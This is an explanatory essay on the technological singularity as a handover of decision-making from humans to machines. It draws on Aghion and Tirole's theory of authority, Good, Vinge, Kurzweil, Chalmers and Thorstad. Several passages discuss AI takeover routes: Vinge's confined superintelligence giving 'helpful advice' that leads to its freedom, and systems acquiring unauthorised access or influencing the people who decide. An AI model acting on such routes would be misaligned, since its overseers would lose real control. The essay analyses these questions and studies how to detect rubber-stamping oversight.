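# The technological singularity as a divide between human and machine decision-making

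## What does the singularity claim about who makes decisions?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and human affairs fundamentally change. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of human history approaching a singularity in the 1950s, and I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge later pointed to machines more intelligent than their builders as a reason to expect one. Some writers now use the word for technological change so fast that it permanently transforms human life, and others use it for a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. In another version, called the decision claim here, the singularity is the point at which the important decisions pass from humans to machines.

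The futurist David Wood describes the technological singularity as a loss of human decision power. Machines far beyond human ability make all the key decisions about the future of life, and no human has a real say in them. He distinguishes this from an "economic singularity", in which machines do almost every job better than people and most of humanity depends on the few who own the machines. If those human owners ran the world through obedient machines, most people would have lost their say, but this would not be a technological singularity in Wood's sense because the owners would still make the key decisions.

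A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that AI has not reached that point. An intelligence explosion is the acceleration that might result from recursive self-improvement, with AI making years of progress in months or less. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is separate from power, since a machine could be well or badly aligned whether it runs everything or has no power at all.

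Wood's fuller definition, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, has four elements: a radical discontinuity in human history; AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, which set it off; a duration of perhaps a decade at most; and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. None of the four concerns who makes decisions. Wood raises that issue when asking how urgently people would need to react once superintelligent AI exists, and answers that by then it would probably be too late. The handover (the passing of real control over important decisions from humans to machines) is therefore a conditional consequence that Wood expects. Wood (2026) writes in *2026 in memes* that after an intelligence explosion, every existing power structure would become subservient to the winning AI unless effective safeguards were in place.

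*What Is the AI Singularity?*, an explainer from the American standards body ANSI, links the singularity to decisions more loosely. It bases the singularity on the idea that AI will make decisions beyond human comprehension. But people can block a decision they do not understand, so this does not amount to handing decisions over to machines.

### Five claims in one

The decision claim is really five claims:

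1. Machines surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Real control over important decisions then passes to the machines.
3. This happens within a short interval, such as Wood's decade.
4. Nobody can undo it.
5. Humans held that control beforehand.

Any of these can be true while others are false. Machines could surpass humans and only advise them. Chess is a very small-scale example, since programs outplay every human but human officials still run the tournaments. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how this could happen in whole societies. Governments might require powerful AIs to obey them and not the companies that built them. Or power might be spread among so many AI owners that no coalition could overthrow the state. Normal democratic rules would then still apply, even though many machines would be smarter than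 any voter.

Control can also pass to machines that are no cleverer than people. An insurer that lets a mediocre program settle claims, because its staff have no time to read them, has handed over those decisions without any singularity. Machines can gain control without permission, too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes deliberate delegation from two other routes to consequential action: a system may have more technical access than its owners authorised, or it may influence the person who has the right to decide.

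The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models gain influence across social and economic life. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals.

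People who write about "loss of control" often conflate handing decisions to machines with being unable to take them back. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions are based on the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. Small shifts can reverse, as when judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

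*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) notes that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Other people make the rest, which is consistent with the claim that humans were in charge before the singularity. But humans can make the decisions without any particular human having much control, so anyone who wants to draw a clear line between before and after has to specify which humans and which decisions they mean.

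### Which decisions are important?

The word "key" is essential to Wood's formulation because nobody considers it a singularity when machines simply make more decisions than people. If every decision counted equally, machines would have overtaken people long ago, since a spam filter sorts more messages in a day than a parliament passes laws in a century.

A decision's importance depends partly on its stakes (how much anyone stands to gain or lose), its reach (how many people it affects) and its reversibility. Unlike a ministry's purchase of a bad printer, a missile launch cannot be undone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, combines stakes and reach in a scale of severity. It also has a scale of persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which is close to reversibility. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) suggests,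 as a working rule, that organisations may delegate routine and reversible actions broadly but should ask for stronger authorisation where an action is costly, risky or difficult to reverse.

The fourth feature is power over later decisions, and it probably matters most for the decision claim. Some decisions determine who makes the next ones. Under company law, as Aghion and Tirole note, shareholders leave wide powers to the directors but keep formal authority over a short list of matters, including mergers, changes to the corporate charter and the election of the directors themselves. Whoever controls these matters can take back the powers left to the directors.

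It also helps with cases where machines make almost all the choices. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents made nearly all the decisions, but the two human choices determined what those decisions were for. Similarly, when a lending program applies one rule to ten million applicants, who chose the rule and who could change it matter more than any single rejection.

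### Formal and real authority

The term "control" still needs a definition, and the decision claim needs a distinction that Aghion and Tirole draw between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. Their model describes firms and does not include machines, but the distinction applies to machines with little change.

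In the model, a principal (a boss) has the right to choose among projects, and an agent (a subordinate) looks into them and recommends one. Finding out which projects are good takes effort. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she does best to approve whatever the agent proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. In these cases, which occur with probability (1 − E) × e, the agent has real authority without formal authority.

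Suppose a minister must approve hospital closures, and a system recommends which hospitals to close. The minister works out the right answer independently 80 per cent of the time, and the system does so 90 per cent of the time. The system then has real authority in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of cases. If ten times as many files arrive and the minister can work out the right answer in only 8 per cent of them, the system's share rises to about 83 per cent. The law is the same as before, the minister's name is on every order, the courts treat the orders as the minister's, and the minister may refuse any of them. But if the minister ends up signing whatever the system recommends, the minister has only formal authority. Overload causes the shift in this example, and urgency has a similar effect in the model because it leaves no time to investigate.

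The minister can lose real authority without being overloaded. In the model, the principal's gain from a little more checking is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and e is how well informed the agent is. In effect, α measures how well the agent's aims fit hers, which for a machine is roughly what alignment is meant to raise. The gain from checking is 0.64B when α and e are both 0.6, and about 0.02B when both are 0.99. The minister therefore has less reason to check a better informed and better aligned system, and loses real authority as the system improves.

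If α really is 0.99, a minister who stops checking loses little, because nearly the same hospitals are closed and the minister does less work. But Aghion and Tirole treat α as given. A minister would have to estimate it, and checking is the most obvious way to notice that it has fallen.

Formal authority is still useful to an ignorant principal. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some of the plausible projects would harm her, and the agent can prove which ones, she can withhold approval until the agent has ruled them out. They also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later, but loses something by doing so. She lets small errors pass and steps in when she would lose more by letting the project continue. A minister in that position still has real authority over the decisions that matter most. The idea that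 nobody can undo a handover then has a fairly exact meaning, which is that people would now lose more by taking a decision back than they could possibly gain, even though they might still have the right to do it on paper.

When the minister loses authority, the machine also does not necessarily gain it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to commercial AI systems, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still give final approval. But the company that sells the system has already limited what the system will recommend, through training that the buyer cannot see or renegotiate. Park calls this stacked delegation. In the ministry's case, some of the authority the minister lost may now belong to people who work for the vendor.

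### What would an observer have to see?

A signature and a high rate of agreement are both poor evidence of who decided. A minister who signs all 500 recommendations may have studied each one and found it sound. Who decided depends on whether the minister would have rejected a bad recommendation.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several safeguards against rubber-stamping that would also test for it: making officials record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. An auditor could also plant a faulty recommendation and see whether anybody stops it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that for approval to mean much, a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*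 (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where these are missing. Its test is whether the institution can still slow, challenge and, if necessary, stop the system.

Park tests the system rather than the official, asking whether an organisation can get it to reverse a recommendation when circumstances call for it. One model was substantially less able to shift after alignment training than before. Park calculates that a system that starts 99 per cent in favour of an option needs at least three times as much room to deviate before it changes sides as one that starts at 90 per cent, which suggests why a strong default is hard to move.

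All of this concerns one office at a time, but the decision claim is about a whole society. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a similar problem in 1958, when he complained that scholars who believed in an American ruling elite had never examined "an array of specific cases" to test their hypothesis. He also warned against a theory that survives every failure by placing another hidden group behind the visible leaders. The sociologist Domhoff thinks Dahl was using method to avoid the substantive question. He may be right, but Dahl's warning applies here, because someone convinced that machines already rule can explain away any human refusal as one that the machines allowed.

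An observer could say the line had been crossed only after seeing a run of important cases (budgets, wars, constitutional changes, the training of the next AI systems) in which the machines' choice differed from what the people with formal authority wanted, and the machines' choice stood. The observer would also have to see people try and fail to take such decisions back, and rule out a company or government covertly steering the machines. The top level of the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale comes close to this, because it describes control mechanisms as fundamentally compromised and corrective measures as ineffective, but it also includes large-scale harm. The decision claim does not require harm, since machines might govern well.

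The observer would also need an earlier record showing that people used to prevail in the same kinds of case and roughly when they stopped. Even then, if officials agreed with the system every time, the records would show almost nothing about whether they could overrule it. To find out, somebody would have to refuse a recommendation on something important and see whether the refusal held.

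## Who put the idea forward, and how do their versions differ?

People worried about machines overtaking them long before anyone spoke of a singularity. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, finds this worry in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The computing pioneer Alan Turing mentioned the novel in a talk around 1951 for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme.

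### Turing and von Neumann

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control "at some stage". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, credits Turing with the idea that machine takeover might follow machine intelligence rapidly. This reading is slightly generous, because Turing expected machines to overtake people quickly but did not say how soon they would take control.

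This is close to the decision claim, but Turing did not explain how a machine that is clever, immortal and good at conversation would come to be in charge of anything. In another broadcast that year he allowed for the opposite outcome. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying that people might keep more intelligent machines "in a subservient position", for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Humans would then feel "greatly humbled", but they would still be in control.

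The word "singularity" came from a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his friend John von Neumann that, as far as the record shows, did not mention intelligent machines. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the acceleration of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity, so the term suits a change whose outcome nobody can predict.

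Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the phrase. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". So the passage is about what humans will care about, and presumably they will still be making the decisions.

### Good changes his mind

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, supplied the mechanism that most later versions depend on. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so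 it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In this version, people's last very important decision is what the machines are for, and everything afterward depends on how well they make it.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave machines a smaller role. He expected them to take over the hardest problems of science, while human scientists "might have to take a back seat", but only to make useful suggestions in politics and economics. Low-grade robots would take orders from people, and eventually there should be a single machine "oracle" under the control of the United Nations.

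The details of Good's version suggest that machines would hold real power, even though humans appear to be in charge. He joked that sensible suggestions would be effective if the machines came in impressive, status-acquiring boxes, which describes how an adviser can gain real authority without any formal authority. He also imagined that America and Russia would build the first two machines, which would meet at a summit and "presumably decide to connect themselves together". He called this a possible route to world government. In this story, the machines make the hugely important decision to merge the most powerful machines of two hostile superpowers.

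In a note to the same essay, Good also repeated an earlier suggestion that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. By that standard, today's language models make judgements constantly, including when they choose the next word of a trivial text. The standard covers decisions that nobody dictated to the machine, and many of those are unimportant.

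The best-known statement of the idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

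Writers often drop that proviso. Barrat complains about the omission in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and an online collection of Good's quotations ends the sentence just before it. Dropping the proviso makes the sentence read like an announcement that the human part of history is over. Good was making a conditional claim about inventing, which doesn't rule out people deciding what to do with the inventions.

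But under Good's proviso, people would know how to supervise the machine only if it told them. The minister from the previous section cannot assess hospital closures but at least knows what an audit is, whereas Good's humans would have to ask the system how to audit it. They might keep every formal power and still depend on the machine's honesty for any actual control.

Good opened the 1965 paper by writing that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He wrote this in a biographical note for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, and Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, obtained the note.

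The note covers Good's whole life and includes only a few lines on machines, without a worked-out argument, so it is weak evidence about the future. It is better evidence about the logic of the idea. Good gave no sign of having changed his mind about whether machines could design better machines. He expected a takeover because he thought rival countries would not hold back. An intelligence explosion could leave either humans or machines in control, depending on other factors.

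### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. In that piece, which the mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Vinge predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". This prediction is about human understanding and leaves open what people could control.

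Ten years later, Vinge (1993) went further in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that the human era would end shortly after people had the means to create superhuman intelligence. He noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches but never properly absorb them. He also thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that people could no more use the kind of machine Good described as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

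The comparison with rabbits shows that a much less intelligent species does not usually control a more intelligent one, but rabbits did not design humans, train them or choose what they wanted. Vinge also argued that confining a more intelligent machine would fail. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of thought for the prisoner would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. The masters would still be approving each piece of advice. Vinge's argument therefore supports the part of the decision claim that Turing had left unsupported, although it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out.

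Vinge listed four routes to the singularity, not all of which depend on AI: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, human-computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. On the last two routes, the superhuman beings are people or started out as people. He called this approach intelligence amplification and suspected it was a much easier route than pure AI. He worried that existing decision support systems were too much like oracles, so he recommended research on systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

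He did not think this would keep ordinary people in charge. He remarked that, in a political setting, computer tools for running group discussions would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". In the version of the essay published as *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that amplifying individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". His best hope was that humans would become their own successors and treat those left behind kindly, "perhaps even giving the stay-behinds the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", which would be formal authority without real power.

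In an interview that Elon University quotes in its profile of him, Vinge called his own vision "very narrow". He said machines as smart as humans would soon lead to machines smarter than any human, which would end the human era. He thought the name "singularity" fitted because things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". But if nobody can know anything about what happens afterwards, nobody can know that machines will make the decisions. The machines might be indifferent to human government, or might insist on it. Vinge can consistently say that people would have no guarantee of staying in control, but to claim that machines will be in control, he would have to know something about what happens after that point.

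### Kurzweil's merger

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, did more than any other book to popularise the term. It defines the singularity, in a passage Transpolitica quotes, as a future period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition describes a period rather than a moment and doesn't mention any transfer of power.

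Kurzweil differs from Good and Vinge mainly in denying that humans and machines will remain two separate sides. His 2005 book is subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. He expects people to extend their brains with computers until the non-biological part does most of the thinking and no clear distinction between human and machine remains. Vinge had allowed for this as one of four routes to the singularity, but Kurzweil considers it the main one.

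If Kurzweil is right, the claim about decisions becomes meaningless rather than false, because it assumes that humans and machines are separate. Suppose a finance minister draws up a budget with an implant that does 99 per cent of the reasoning. Kurzweil would presumably say that the minister decided, just as people now say that a minister decided when most of the work happened in neurons the minister has never thought about.

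The merger does not fully settle the question, though. If a company trains the implant and can update it overnight, some of the authority over the budget may belong to the company, as Park argued about commercial AI systems that are not implanted. Some people would also refuse the implant or be unable to afford one, and a line would still separate them from enhanced people.

### Sorting the meanings

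By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several incompatible ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The accelerating change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The event horizon school holds that technology will produce minds smarter than human ones, after which the future will be different in kind. The intelligence explosion school holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, matches the schools to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. This is slightly too simple, since Vinge built on Good's work and also described an intellectual runaway.

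Yudkowsky distinguished each school's core claim from a stronger claim that its supporters often add. The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Supporters of accelerating change say that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so its progress is fairly predictable. This is hard to reconcile with the strong event horizon claim, that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, or with the strong explosion claim, that a machine might go very suddenly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. None of the core claims concerns who makes decisions, so a believer in any school has to add a premise about control to reach the decision claim.

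Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the subject more finely. Sandberg (2013), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, distinguished nine meanings:

- accelerating change, with technology growing exponentially or faster and society changing along with it;
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- an intelligence explosion;
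- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route;
- a prediction horizon, beyond which present knowledge is no guide;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, which could include posthumans or AIs succeeding humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which a more interconnected world becomes more productive and less stable until a crisis changes how it works;
- an inflection point, where growth that had been speeding up begins to slow down;
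- infinite progress, where some rate of progress goes to infinity in a finite time, which would be a mathematical singularity.

Only the phase-transition meaning includes the replacement of humanity, as one possibility among several. In the inflection-point meaning, the singularity is when change starts to slow down. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines the singularity broadly enough to cover most of the list, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. A shift from human to machine decision-making would be one such change, but so would many others that left parliaments and company boards in place.

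### Announcements that it has begun

The range of meanings matters in practice because prominent people have started to announce that the singularity is here. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so taken literally, Altman was saying that the process had become irreversible. The rest of the essay was milder. Altman pointed out that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a larval version of recursive self-improvement, but distinguished this from a system updating its own code with full autonomy. He also wrote that society would have to decide on the broad limits within which people used AI, which implies that society is still making decisions.

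Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said less about the singularity but made stronger claims. In February 2025 he said that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and in January 2026 he wrote on X that we had entered it. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said that he had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. In context, Musk seems to have meant that AI had made programmers far more productive, though Holz was still choosing the projects.

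Klainerman responded to this kind of announcement in October 2026. He took the event horizon to mean achieving a system capable of autonomous self-improvement, and concluded that AI had not crossed that threshold. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a fixed learning framework designed by humans. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman accepted that these systems improve parts of their own learning machinery, but argued that none comes close to a general, self-sustaining acceleration.

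He compared the problem to making life in a laboratory. Chemists have had substantial success with individual components of a cell, but reactions that work in isolation may fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has assembled components that sustain one another. The comparison is a useful warning against treating a collection of separate demonstrations as an intelligence explosion. But it does not show that the parts of AI research will be as hard to combine, and AI developers have the advantage that human engineers can fill the gaps in the meantime.

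Klainerman's other argument is that the great discoveries of science did not come from moving faster inside an existing framework. He asks what loss function (the score that training pushes a system to improve) would have led to calculus or quantum mechanics, and says believers in an intelligence explosion must explain how optimisation could produce new concepts. This shifts the burden of proof without showing that optimisation cannot produce them. He wrote this weeks after OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. He accepted that many of the new AI results were correct but denied that solving problems, however hard, amounts to inventing theories.

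Klainerman and Altman did not really disagree about whether AI had begun to improve itself without people, since Altman had already said it had not. Anthropic said the same a year later. They differ over what to expect next and whether a partial version of this self-improvement loop deserves such a dramatic name.

None of this tests the decision claim directly. Klainerman comes closest when he observes that current AI systems improve relative to objectives that people supply. A system could learn to redesign itself without help while people still chose its objectives. People could also stop choosing those objectives, out of haste or lack of interest, while the system still needed engineers to improve it.

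## Would machines that match human intelligence go on to far surpass it?

Good got from a machine cleverer than people to an intelligence explosion in one sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers broke the reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of the argument holds only if no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, gets in the way:

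1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Most people who expect a singularity expect it to happen much faster, but he wanted premises that were easy to defend.

### The premises

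Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second argument is weaker because of a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on that planet. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

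Some philosophers object that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce a genius. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, because a more accurate simulation of an ordinary person's brain would still have ordinary intelligence. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. To deny the premise, someone would have to believe that humans are already near the maximum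 possible intelligence, or that human skill at building minds stops at exactly the human level, and either would be a strange coincidence.

The third premise is Good's explosion, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

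Suppose that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some suitable scale. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, they reach that level in 49 generations. Now suppose that the thesis fails and the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. The machines would then never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than people, however many generations followed. Both sequences begin with the same 10 per cent gain, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at the first generation alone.

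Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis beyond one example. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

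Chalmers repeated a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion, which he had heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". People have been training teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggested that pupils' brains have limits, so a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Designing machines might be different, but anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion has to show that it is.

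### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a loss of interest and a ban. If machines turned out to be bad at designing better machines, the third premise would be false, but this would not be a defeater. Without this restriction the argument would be trivial, because it would amount to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

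Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents superintelligence, it will most likely be a decision by people or the machines themselves not to build the next generation. His argument therefore leads to superintelligence only if nobody successfully makes that decision. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent the development of AI more intelligent than humans, because a foreign power might then build it first. Good came to expect a machine takeover for much the same reason.

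### Thorstad's five objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. Its objections are about growth, so they apply mostly to the third premise.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who claim that growth will stay exponential or faster until machines exceed people as much as people exceed mice. The claim is extraordinary, so he thinks it deserves a low probability until strong evidence supports it. The third premise could still be true, but Chalmers can't treat it as the default. Chalmers can partly answer this objection, because he allows decades for each step and Thorstad is mainly attacking a rapid explosion.

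Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. Drug development, farming and chipmaking all need much more research for each advance than they once did. If AI design is similar, each generation of machines, however clever, will face a harder problem than the last, and the proportionality thesis will eventually fail.

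Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods, which in Thorstad's comparison of research to fishing would be like finding another pond. He also thinks a 10 per cent gain in ability could easily bring breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 per cent. Thorstad and Chalmers disagree about whether the systems doing the research would improve faster than the problem gets harder, and philosophy alone can't settle that.

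The third objection is that bottlenecks would limit the pace of progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Machines might write software in seconds, but a mine, a power station or a chip factory might still take years to build. Bottlenecks cast more doubt on the words "soon after" in the third premise than on the eventual result. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

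Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, more densely packed chips are harder to keep cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think that human brains are close to the limit. He also classes resource shortages as defeaters, so he could accept much of this objection without giving up a premise. But his conclusion becomes less useful for predicting what will happen as he counts more ordinary obstacles as defeaters.

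The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chip in 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as the best chip in 1972, and hardly anyone thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This depends partly on how intelligence is measured, as Chalmers had warned, because a measure that explodes can always be converted into one that doesn't. The objection is also stronger against people who expect faster chips to produce an explosion than against Chalmers, who envisions machines that could design better algorithms.

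Thorstad is more convincing about Turing. One example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that gains will continue through dozens of generations. Citing him also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have done what he did.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more detailed case. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom gets an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance falls as machines improve. He supports this with the history of computing, in which capacity kept doubling on what he takes to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that chipmakers kept up the doubling only by spending far more labour and money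 on it over time.

These objections are good reasons not to be confident in the third premise, though they don't refute it. They barely affect the second premise. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what people know now, and a handover of decision-making might not need more than that. A machine slightly better than the best officials at every part of their work could end up running a finance ministry, even if its intelligence never far surpassed theirs.

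### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of the premises assume that a machine can be more or less intelligent than a person. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but its comparison with a mouse still requires a scale of intelligence.

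The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence in 2019. As Thorstad summarises it, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. A system that has memorised a million answers may therefore be less intelligent than one that works out a new game in five minutes. But the result depends on the range of tasks, so this definition doesn't give a single ranking of all minds. In an earlier essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that ability also depends on a mind's body and surroundings. He doubted, for example, that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

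Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, has objected that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He also argues that speed can't replace intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Chalmers, however, considers the effect of speed on human-level reasoning. He thinks a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond people, even if it reasoned no better than they do.

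Chalmers answers the objection about bodies and surroundings by saying that developers can give a machine a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems. This seems right, although a machine that has to learn from crops or clinical trials will often have to wait for the crops to grow or the trials to finish.

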